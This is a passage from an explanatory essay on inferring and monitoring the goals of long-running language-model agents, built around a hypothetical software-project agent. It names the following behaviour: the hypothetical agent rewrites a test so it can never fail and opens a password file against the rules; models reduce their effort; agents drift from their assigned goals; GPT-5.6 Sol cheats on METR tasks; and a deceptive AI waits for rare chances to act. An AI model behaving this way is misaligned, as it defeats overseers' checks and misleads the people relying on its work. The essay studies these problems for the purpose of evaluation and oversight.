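| Failures no longer show on the page, but still hold up work | Switches it off | Leaves the test on | Switches it off |
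| Both | Leaves the test on | Leaves the test on | Leaves the test on |

The last column shows why Ward and colleagues look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that, if secured, would change the agent's behaviour. Securing one outcome at a time would suggest that this agent has neither aim.

Checking whether an agent acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed detects means as well as ends. A robot that makes coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. So even if guaranteeing a clean page changes what the agent does, a clean page may not be its final aim. The agent may be tidying the page so that people notice real failures sooner. The owner can check this by setting up a message that alerts everyone to each real failure. If the agent then stops tidying, the clean page was only a means of getting failures noticed.

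This method works only if the agent notices the new settings and responds sensibly. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the agent's own reasons if the agent always responds to a change in the best way and changes course only when it gains by doing so. An agent that never reads the new settings will switch off the test regardless of what it wants.

Telling an agent that an outcome is already guaranteed can also change its behavior for reasons unrelated to whether it intended that outcome. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it complied. It refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, and named it in English. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the subject obvious or made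 GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

A vague aim is also harder to guarantee. The owner can guarantee a clean page by changing the settings, but to guarantee that the project will be in good shape, she would first have to decide what counts as good shape. She would then have to convince the agent that the project will stay that way for three months, whatever the agent does.

### Is the goal only in the eye of the observer?

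Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want it only if it can eat it now, or may just want to stop being hungry. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. Somebody has to choose one of these descriptions before calculating a score, so the score shows how well that description fits, not what the mouse wants. Dennett's view, which MacDermott and colleagues start from, allows several descriptions to be equally good, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that in that case there is no underlying property to measure.

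One of their less troubling examples replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, so random movement can't be told from the best strategy. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of 0 if the observer considers only where it ends up, which seems right for an outcome the mouse can't affect. The example with two mice is more serious. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable as the number of options grows. The same problem arises for a software agent that works alongside people and other agents.

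They also don't think that looking inside a system would be enough to determine its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and gave another program the networks' internal weights. The program did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the networks were tiny and the program was given only their weights, not their activity as they ran.

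The best reply to the main argument is that the score is relative but not arbitrary. Observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the candidate goals will calculate the same score, just as people who agree on a frame of reference will agree on a car's speed. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more than this, since they describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Experiments could also answer several of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. For example, a researcher could test whether the mouse wants cheese now by offering it cheese that it can only eat later. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

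This reply is good enough for most practical purposes, but the observer still has to think of the right descriptions. An owner who considers only whether her agent wants a healthy project or a clean page will not discover that it is mainly keeping down the bill for computing time. If the agent's aim is vague, there may also be no answer to whether forty open bug reports are few enough for it. This need not mean that the agent has no aim, since the owner can have an aim without knowing whether forty is few enough for her.

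### Longer runs, new situations and interventions

A single choice shows very little, but a longer run is good evidence against chance. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, each choice adds 0.19 to the score on average. After 25 choices the total is about 4.8, so the observations are typically about 120 times as probable for a mouse that wants cheese, at that level of skill, as for one that moves at random. However, a longer run can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions.

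Long runs of real work reveal more about a system's goal than CoinRun's training levels do, because circumstances change along the way. For example, once the release is out, keeping the project healthy is no longer a reason to put off replacing the component.

New situations can separate goals in this way, but the observer then has to know what the agent believes as well as what it wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how little past behaviour may reveal about this even when the goal is known. They imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to get the best average result for patients. It has learned exactly how well each works on the patients it sees. Doctors now want to use it for people who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models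 of the world, either of which the system might have. From their equations, the average results are:

| | A, usual patients | B, usual patients | A, with the second drug | B, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit everything observed so far, but the system will choose B for the new patients under the first model and A under the second.

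The observer can still set limits on each treatment's average result with the second drug. In the example, 40% of the usual patients already have good blood pressure. Patients with both good blood pressure and a good result make up 20% of all patients under A and 40% under B. Nobody has seen what better blood pressure would do for the other 60%. With the second drug, A's average must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and B's between 0.4 and 1. The advantage of B over A could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If good blood pressure had been more common among the usual patients, the ranges would have been narrower, and the observer might have been able to rule one out.

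Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that act optimally and have learned the true effects of their actions in the original setting. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether such an agent regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair. In the software project, a surprising action in new circumstances is therefore ambiguous. If the agent leaves the test off after the release, it may not care about the test, or it may believe that somebody has moved the check elsewhere.

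Interventions let the observer choose the situation instead of waiting for one to arise. In a 2016 result that Arghal and colleagues cite, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an experimenter who can design environments and watch the agent act in them can in principle identify its goal. But the agent must act optimally, carry its goal over perfectly to every new environment and have full information about the environment it is in. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet these strict conditions. They add that an agent that fails at a task may have the goal but lack the ability, and that one with a hidden goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal.

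Unlike a mouse, a software agent can be started several times from the same point. Its owner can copy the agent's record and the project's files in week nine, then change one thing in half of the copies, such as whether the unreliable test shows on the status page. She needs many copies because the same model may act differently from one run to the next. The change must also look like an ordinary part of the project, because an agent that recognises a test may act as it predicts the tester wants.

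## Do language-model agents pursue anything beyond the next step?

A sceptic might tell the owner not to bother copying her agent in week nine, because it runs on a language model, and a language model only ever produces the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. On this view, the agent has no aim for her to discover, either for the three months or for a single afternoon.

A token is much smaller than a step. An agent may produce hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it issues one command, so it could plan ahead within a step and still lose track of a project from one week to the next. Researchers have mostly studied the two scales separately.

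### The argument from the next token

The sceptic argues that a language model aims at the next token, if it aims at anything, because its only output is a probability for each possible next token and training adjusted it to make those probabilities accurate.

The first premise is true, but the right probability for the next token often depends on words that come later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues with "a" or "an". Suppose 70% of writers would choose "accountant", 20% "bookkeeper" and 10% "clerk". The correct probability for "an" is then 0.7, and a model can assign that probability only if something in it reflects which noun is likely to follow.

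The same holds for whole documents, because

P(text) = P(first token) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

If a model gives every next token the right probability, it also produces whole texts with the right probabilities. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), if a test can tell a model's passages from real ones, the model's predictions of single tokens can still be improved. Training on single tokens therefore puts some pressure on a model to get long passages right.

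A second problem with the sceptic's conclusion is that the way a system produces its output doesn't determine what its makers selected it for. A chess program plays one move at a time, but its makers may have kept it because it wins games. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, often by rewarding whole answers or finished tasks. That training can make a token more likely because of what it led to thousands of tokens later.

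Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that engineers build and train these models on next-token prediction, but think the word "just" understates what they are. Users want jokes and advice, and wouldn't be satisfied with just any next token. This is right about what the models are for, but it doesn't settle whether a model has an aim of its own, since a joke book also gives people what they want without having any aims.

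The argument that next-token prediction rules out long-term aims is even weaker for agents. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that a model running in the agent loop can implement a policy over actions by predicting tokens. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't rule out planning or long-term aims, and whether a given model plans ahead is an empirical question.

### Choosing the rhyme first

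In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the *activations* of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it wrote a rhyming couplet. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. The first line ended in "grab it", and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found activations representing "rabbit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

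Such activity might have been a by-product with no influence on the line, so they changed it. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. Haiku therefore had a word in place before it began the line, and that word affected how the line went. (Anthropic has since replaced this model several times.)

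Other researchers have looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a simpler test for models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The experimenter calculates the average activation for a family of rhymes, adds it at a single token, such as the line break, and checks whether the rhyme changes many tokens later. The same test works for questions if the experimenter makes the change at the question mark.

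*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports results that partly disagree with Anthropic's. It distinguishes *forward planning*, in which a model's internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word, from *backward planning*, in which the later word also shapes the words before it, as "accountant" does with "an". Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded at simple tasks like the one about the accountant. When they wrote verse, the models kept track of when a line was about to end and what it had to rhyme with, but even the large ones did no backward planning. When the researchers steered models towards chosen words in prose, they found both kinds of planning, and both increased with model size.

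Both results can be true because the models differ. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that whether planning information settles at a particular place inside a model depends on the model's size and design, and that a model can hold plenty of information suitable for planning without having such a place. The next-token argument is therefore false of at least some models. But a rhyme is only about ten tokens away, while a repair that the agent put off in week one may be millions of tokens away by week nine.

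### Four reasons for an unfinished repair

Suppose the unreliable test is still off in week nine. The owner may suspect that her agent never cared about it, but there are at least four explanations, and she can check them in different ways:

| Why the test may still be off | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| The agent can't repair it | Give it the repair as a separate job |
| The record no longer mentions it | Put the note back and see what happens |
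| The agent is now pursuing something else | See whether it still leaves the test off when it is able to repair it and has the note |
| Chance | Run several copies from the same point |

Experiments on long tasks differ mainly in how many of these they can rule out. The usual measure, whether the agent finished the job, rules out none.

### Less effort on bigger jobs

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has for a given goal, and they score it as

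(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A model that does its best scores 1, even if its best isn't very good. One that does no better than chance scores 0. (The score for the mouse and its cheese had a different purpose, which was to show how well a goal predicts behaviour.)

The tasks take place in *Blocksworld*, a simple simulated world with three to five blocks. In the first task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging nine measurements brings it down to about 0.27. Everitt and colleagues then work out the score as follows:

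1. They ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always uses the two blocks it thinks are tallest.
3. They compare the model's real towers with the simulated builder's towers and with random ones.

If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers 18 and the model's 17, the model would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

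In a second task, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

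Lack of ability doesn't explain this well, since the models had shown that they could measure. The researchers also found that the longer text wasn't the cause. Chance is an unlikely explanation too, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The models may have been pursuing something else as well. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model that scored low on building towers might score high on finishing quickly if that were measured.

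Developers have since replaced all eight models, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the simulation's replies. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, though its method is still useful. If the software agent repairs the test promptly when that is its only job, but leaves it disabled for nine weeks when the repair is part of a larger job, the owner can rule out inability as the reason.

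### Wrong moves on a blurred map

An agent can also use all its abilities and still fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Bellot and colleagues showed how hard it is to tell what an agent believes from its behaviour alone, so Arghal and colleagues tried to read an agent's beliefs from its activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, simple mazes shown in full as text and had it try to reach a goal square by moving one square at a time.

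The model's moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests the model wasn't relying on something like a habit of going right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that this comes from training on text about many games in which keys mean progress. An observer who saw only the run with the door would have concluded, almost correctly, that the model picked up the key as a means to an end.

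To find out what the model took the maze to look like, they trained a second program, a *probe*, to say from the activations what was in each square. It got about 70% of the squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but blurred them over several squares. The researchers then worked out the best move on this decoded map and compared it with what the model did:

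| Size of maze | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes in the real maze that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

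This is a promising way to separate belief from aim, but the evidence is still thin. The model's moves fit the real maze better than the decoded map at every size, so the map can't be a faithful copy of whatever guides the model. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the goal, but this also makes more moves count as right. Changing the model's activations changed its moves only when the researchers intervened on every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it answers. Intervening on every layer where it reads the maze is much like showing it another maze.

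They also looked for plans by training a program to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations before the first move. Using activations from before the model had reasoned about the maze, the program predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Using activations from after the reasoning, it predicted the first move more accurately (66.5%) but did worse on sequences of five or more. Random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1% of the time, though it is easy to beat because a path through a maze often goes straight for several squares. Still, the activations seem to have contained rough information about the route, which became harder to extract once the model had chosen its first move.

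### An agent that keeps its old shares

A maze takes a few dozen moves at most, and nobody tries to talk the agent out of reaching the end. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied longer runs with more temptation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). An agent manages the portfolio of an invented company, Apex Capital, and trades each quarter. Its instructions tell it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each share serves one of these goals at the expense of the other.

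*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. The researchers measured drift in purchases by comparing the share of its budget that an agent spent on the right companies with and without pressure. If the agent spent 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

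In one experiment, agents told either to make profits or to cut emissions received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. When the agents' instructions only stated the goal, drift from it after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit agents and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions agents. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's one and only goal.

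Another experiment more closely resembles the software project. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, return to its real goal and sell the polluting companies. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and most of the agents drifted more after longer phases. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, but in the hardest version, with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and emails in favour of profits, its drift score for failing to sell was 0.72.

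Failing to sell old shares was a more common fault throughout than buying the wrong ones. After the change of goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares, but the longer it had pursued profits, the more of its old shares it kept. Somebody checking only its purchases would have approved nearly all of them, even though the fund remained full of polluting companies. Similarly, checking the commands run by the agent that switched off a test would not reveal its mistake, because the mistake was never switching the test back on.

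Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing the record that the agent had to continue:

- They replaced the profit phase with one token repeated until the text was equally long. Drift mostly fell, so the distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem.
- They replaced the agent's earlier messages and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such messages, as it would if the agent were copying the pattern of its own past behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive.
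- They deleted the record but left the portfolio as it was. Drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase, so the complexity of the portfolio wasn't to blame.

Loss of context doesn't explain these results, because the agent still had its instructions in its context. If anything, it had too much context. In the software project, for example, a record of eight postponed repairs may make a ninth postponement more likely. It is less clear whether the agent's goal changed or it was just repeating its past behaviour. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, the ones that had drifted further more often named the other goal or a mixture of the two. But this doesn't show that their goals had changed, because an agent that copies its past behaviour may also do so in its answers.

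### A drift that newer models inherit

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the experiments with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Given clear instructions and the same pressure as in the original experiments, none of these models drifted beyond small fluctuations over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

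They then let each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued to drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when they reasoned first. They generally identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In the hardest version, which began with 32 quarters of pursuing the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the old shares, as Haiku had.

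The apparent drift was partly a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told that its budget included the shares it already held. A vague aim leaves much more room for such readings.

One of the other tests is difficult to interpret. Menon and colleagues gave an agent the goal of making profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on making profits, which the researchers count as a failure to adopt the new goal. That is a failure if the agent should always follow its current instructions. But an agent would also go on making profits if it had a stable aim of its own or merely copied its earlier trades, and the test results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

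In a second setting, the agent ranked insured hospital patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered much better here after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. In both settings, the agent chose between two goals, and it was nearly always clear which action served which goal. Neither setting shows how well an agent keeps to a goal it first has to interpret.

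### A vending machine that goes wrong on some days

Experimenters need to interfere less in a simulated business, because the agent has many chances to go wrong by itself. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. No single decision is difficult, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Menon and colleagues cite the study to show how much models differed in their ability to follow a complex goal for that long.

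The same model could also behave very differently from one run to the next. The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order, then go off on a tangent and rarely recover. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and when the record grew too long for the model to take in, so loss of context isn't the obvious cause. Neither is inability, at least for models that had succeeded in other runs. These models are now out of date, but comparing their runs is still instructive, because an owner who saw only a collapsed run would badly misjudge what the agent usually does.

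### The same mistake or a different one each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made this variation between runs their subject. They ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They run the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

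*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one. *Variance* is how much its results differ from one another. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance, which is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake.

One of their tasks is SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and a set of tests checks the repair. Take a single test, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the agent passes in a share p of its runs, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p:

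| Runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. With many tests, it measures whether an agent fails the same ones every time. An agent that always passes one test and never passes another has an error-incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each of them half the time has 0.5, although both pass half the tests overall.

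Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The more a task led a model to reason or act, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder tasks take longer, they also compared runs on the same task, splitting them at the median length. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, although both halves did about equally well.

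The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, so averaging four would leave about a quarter of it. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as deleting a customer's data can't be repeated and averaged.

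Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected, with some justice. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a system with almost no error can still be highly "incoherent" by this measure, as the last row of the table shows. He adds that the results on size are mixed and, if anything, lean the other way. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result on length. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more, so the extra variety would come from the questions and not from the models.

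RobertM also says the paper assumes away an AI that deceives people in pursuit of a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replies that such a system would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true if the system acts on that goal in every run, but if it waited for a rare opportunity, its failures would look like variance.

Another person from the paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had measured. The measure shows whether a model does the same thing every time, not whether it pursues one goal within a single run. If the owner starts ten copies of her agent from week nine, five might pursue a clean status page while the other five work on the project. The variance between copies would be high, but each copy would pursue one goal from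 start to finish.

Low variance doesn't prove that an agent has an aim. An agent that can't repair a disabled test will leave it off in all ten runs, and so will an agent that wants it off. Because both agents make the same error every time, the error is entirely bias in both cases.

Measuring bias also requires a right answer, as Hägele and colleagues say, which is why they mostly used tasks with definite answers. For open-ended questions about AI safety, they could report only how much the answers varied. The owner of the software project would have the same difficulty. If her ten copies left her with ten different projects, all in good shape, the variance would be high even though nothing had gone wrong.

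## Does checking each step show what a whole run is for?

After three months, the owner of the software project will usually have one run of her agent to check, not ten copies to compare. She can check it in three ways. She can decide whether each command is acceptable on its own, judge only the project as it now stands, or judge each step in light of her instruction and everything the agent had done before it.

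Suppose the agent did three things that she would object to:

| What the agent did | Each step alone | The result alone | Each step with the task and the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a file of customers' passwords, against the rules | Shows it | Doesn't show it, because the project looks the same | Shows it |
| Switched off the unreliable test and never came back to it | Shows a defensible decision | Shows it only if she looks for disabled tests | Shows it, because the repair was due after the release |
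| Rewrote a difficult test so that it could never fail | Shows it only if she reads the change closely | Doesn't show it, because the test passes | Shows it, if she knows what the test was for |

The method in the last column does best but takes the most work. A reviewer, in practice usually another language model, has to read three months of records and remember at week nine what the agent wrote in week one.

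### Results that depend on how the agent got them

Many tests of agents check only the result, because it is often easier to check than a long record. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into the limits of this approach in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this horizon as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent succeeds at half the time.

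In some runs the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. METR calls this cheating, and it had to decide what to do with those runs:

| How METR counts the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

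The first figure comes from METR's standard method. The second is so uncertain because leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. The model's final submissions are the same in every row, so a tester who saw only whether they passed would have reported the third figure. To get the first, METR had to look at how the model reached its results.

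An honest result can also mislead if the check comes too early. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own earlier code as the requirements change, because code can keep passing its tests while becoming harder to build on. In its example, small shortcuts accumulate until the share of correct behaviour falls from 1.00 to 0.10. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) similarly criticises tests that start every task from human-written code. An agent may do well on each task yet leave code that makes the next one harder, and these tests miss the problem because they never have the agent build on its own code.

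This is a serious problem for the owner, because being easy to work on next year is part of what she means by "good shape". She can't yet fully inspect the result she cares about when the three months end.

### How well models judge steps

So she may prefer to have a model go through the steps. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well models do this. They collected 1,000 runs in which agents answered questions, did research on the web, used software tools or dealt with customers. People then gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

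- +1 if the step was correct and moved the task forward
- 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, such as trying a web page that turned out to be unavailable
- −1 if it was wrong or harmful

A step's label depends partly on the steps before it. After a mistake, every later step that relies on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to something unrelated. Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

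Twenty language models then labelled the same steps, each given the complete run. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before it answers, agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of the steps. It did worse at finding the first error in a run, succeeding in 65.8% of runs, where reporting no error counted as correct if the run had none. Fan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to see that a late step is wrong than to find the error that led to it.

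The models did worse on longer runs. On the longest quarter, their accuracy on single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.49 percentage points, and their accuracy on the first error fell by 10.79 to 21.67. The average run in the collection has fewer than nine steps, so even the longest are very short compared with three months of work on a software project. If the decline continues at greater lengths, and nothing in the data suggests that it stops, the owner can't expect to find the week her project started to go wrong just by giving a model the whole record.

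The models also had trouble with the middle label and often called a neutral step good. Fan and colleagues point out that the usefulness of such a step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. But they instruct the models to judge each step only by the information available when the agent took it. That is a fair way to assess the decision, but it doesn't reliably show what the decision contributed, and a single score can't always reflect both.

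### Can step judgements be added up?

The owner can't judge how well a run went from its proportion of good steps alone, because an agent that gives up early has less time to make mistakes. The small Qwen3-4B, one of the five models that produced the runs, had the lowest success rate but a fairly high proportion of good steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. Similarly, a software agent that closed one bug report correctly and did nothing for the rest of the three months would have a perfect record by this measure.

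Fan and colleagues tried adding up in a more favourable setting. For each of a set of research questions they had eight attempts, and a judge had to choose one. It could pick the first attempt that it thought had succeeded, the one with the most good steps, or the one with the highest share of good steps. It could also combine the methods, by first keeping the attempts it thought had succeeded and then comparing their steps. The percentages that Fan and colleagues published fit a test of 53 questions, so the table gives the number of questions for which the chosen attempt was right:

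| Judge | Verdict on the whole | Most good steps | Highest share of good steps | Verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20 | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 19 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 30 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

Counting steps did worse than a single verdict on the whole attempt for the three stronger judges and better for the two weaker ones. Combining the two beat the verdict alone for all five, so the step labels contain some information that the verdict doesn't. The differences are small, though. Adding the step labels gained Gemini one question, and the largest gain for any judge was eight.

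Fan and colleagues also let the judges label steps without carrying earlier mistakes forward. In the combined method, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 34 right choices to 27 and Gemini from 31 to 28, while plain DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 26 to 28. Judges that can follow the consequences of a mistake seem to make fewer right choices when they treat steps as independent, though again the results differ by only a few questions.

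Another approach is to look at steps separately but leave the verdict until the end. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, built a system of this kind called CRATE, for agents that operate phone apps. It works in two stages:

1. For each step, a model sees the task, the screen before the action, and the action. It writes down what on the screen matters for the task and what the action does. It doesn't see the other steps, and it doesn't say whether the action was right.
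2. A model then reads all these reports in order, along with the task and the final screen. It lists every condition that the task sets, and passes the run only if there is clear evidence that the agent met each one.

In one example, the task was to open two news articles, and the agent opened only one. No single action was a mistake, so a report on any one of them would have shown no problem. The second stage caught the omission by counting. A rival system, which judged selected parts of the run together, passed the run.

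With the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B doing both jobs, CRATE gave the right verdict on 93.0% of 116 runs from a public benchmark. But 89 of those runs had failed, so a judge that failed every run would have scored 76.7%. On 62 runs that Yang and colleagues recorded on a real phone, CRATE was right 83.9% of the time.

They used these 62 runs, of which 24 had succeeded and 38 had failed, to test how much the step reports help. They kept the second stage and changed what it received. The numbers of mistakes follow from the rates they published:

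| What the second stage received | Model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step reports and final screen | Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 2 | 52 |
| | GPT-4o | 7 | 5 | 50 |
| All screens and actions, without reports | Qwen2.5-VL | 26 | 0 | 36 |
| | GPT-4o | 8 | 5 | 49 |
| Final screen only | Qwen2.5-VL | 2 | 9 | 51 |
| | GPT-4o | 1 | 13 | 48 |

When given the raw run, Qwen judged almost every run successful. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of material, and GPT-4o, which handles long inputs better, hardly needed the reports. With only the final screen, the models gave nearly as many correct verdicts as with the full system, but both marked many successful runs as failures because the last screen often doesn't show what the agent did earlier.

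This supports writing short reports on steps when a judge can't take in the whole run. It doesn't show that verdicts on steps can be added up, because CRATE's first stage gives no verdicts, and Yang and colleagues never tested a version without the second stage. A single model still has to relate the steps to the task at the end, with everything in view.

Advantages in reinforcement learning add up to a measure of the whole run only because each one accounts for what the agent will do later. Labels that must be assigned without hindsight leave out this later behavior by design, so there is no reason to expect their sum to measure the run.

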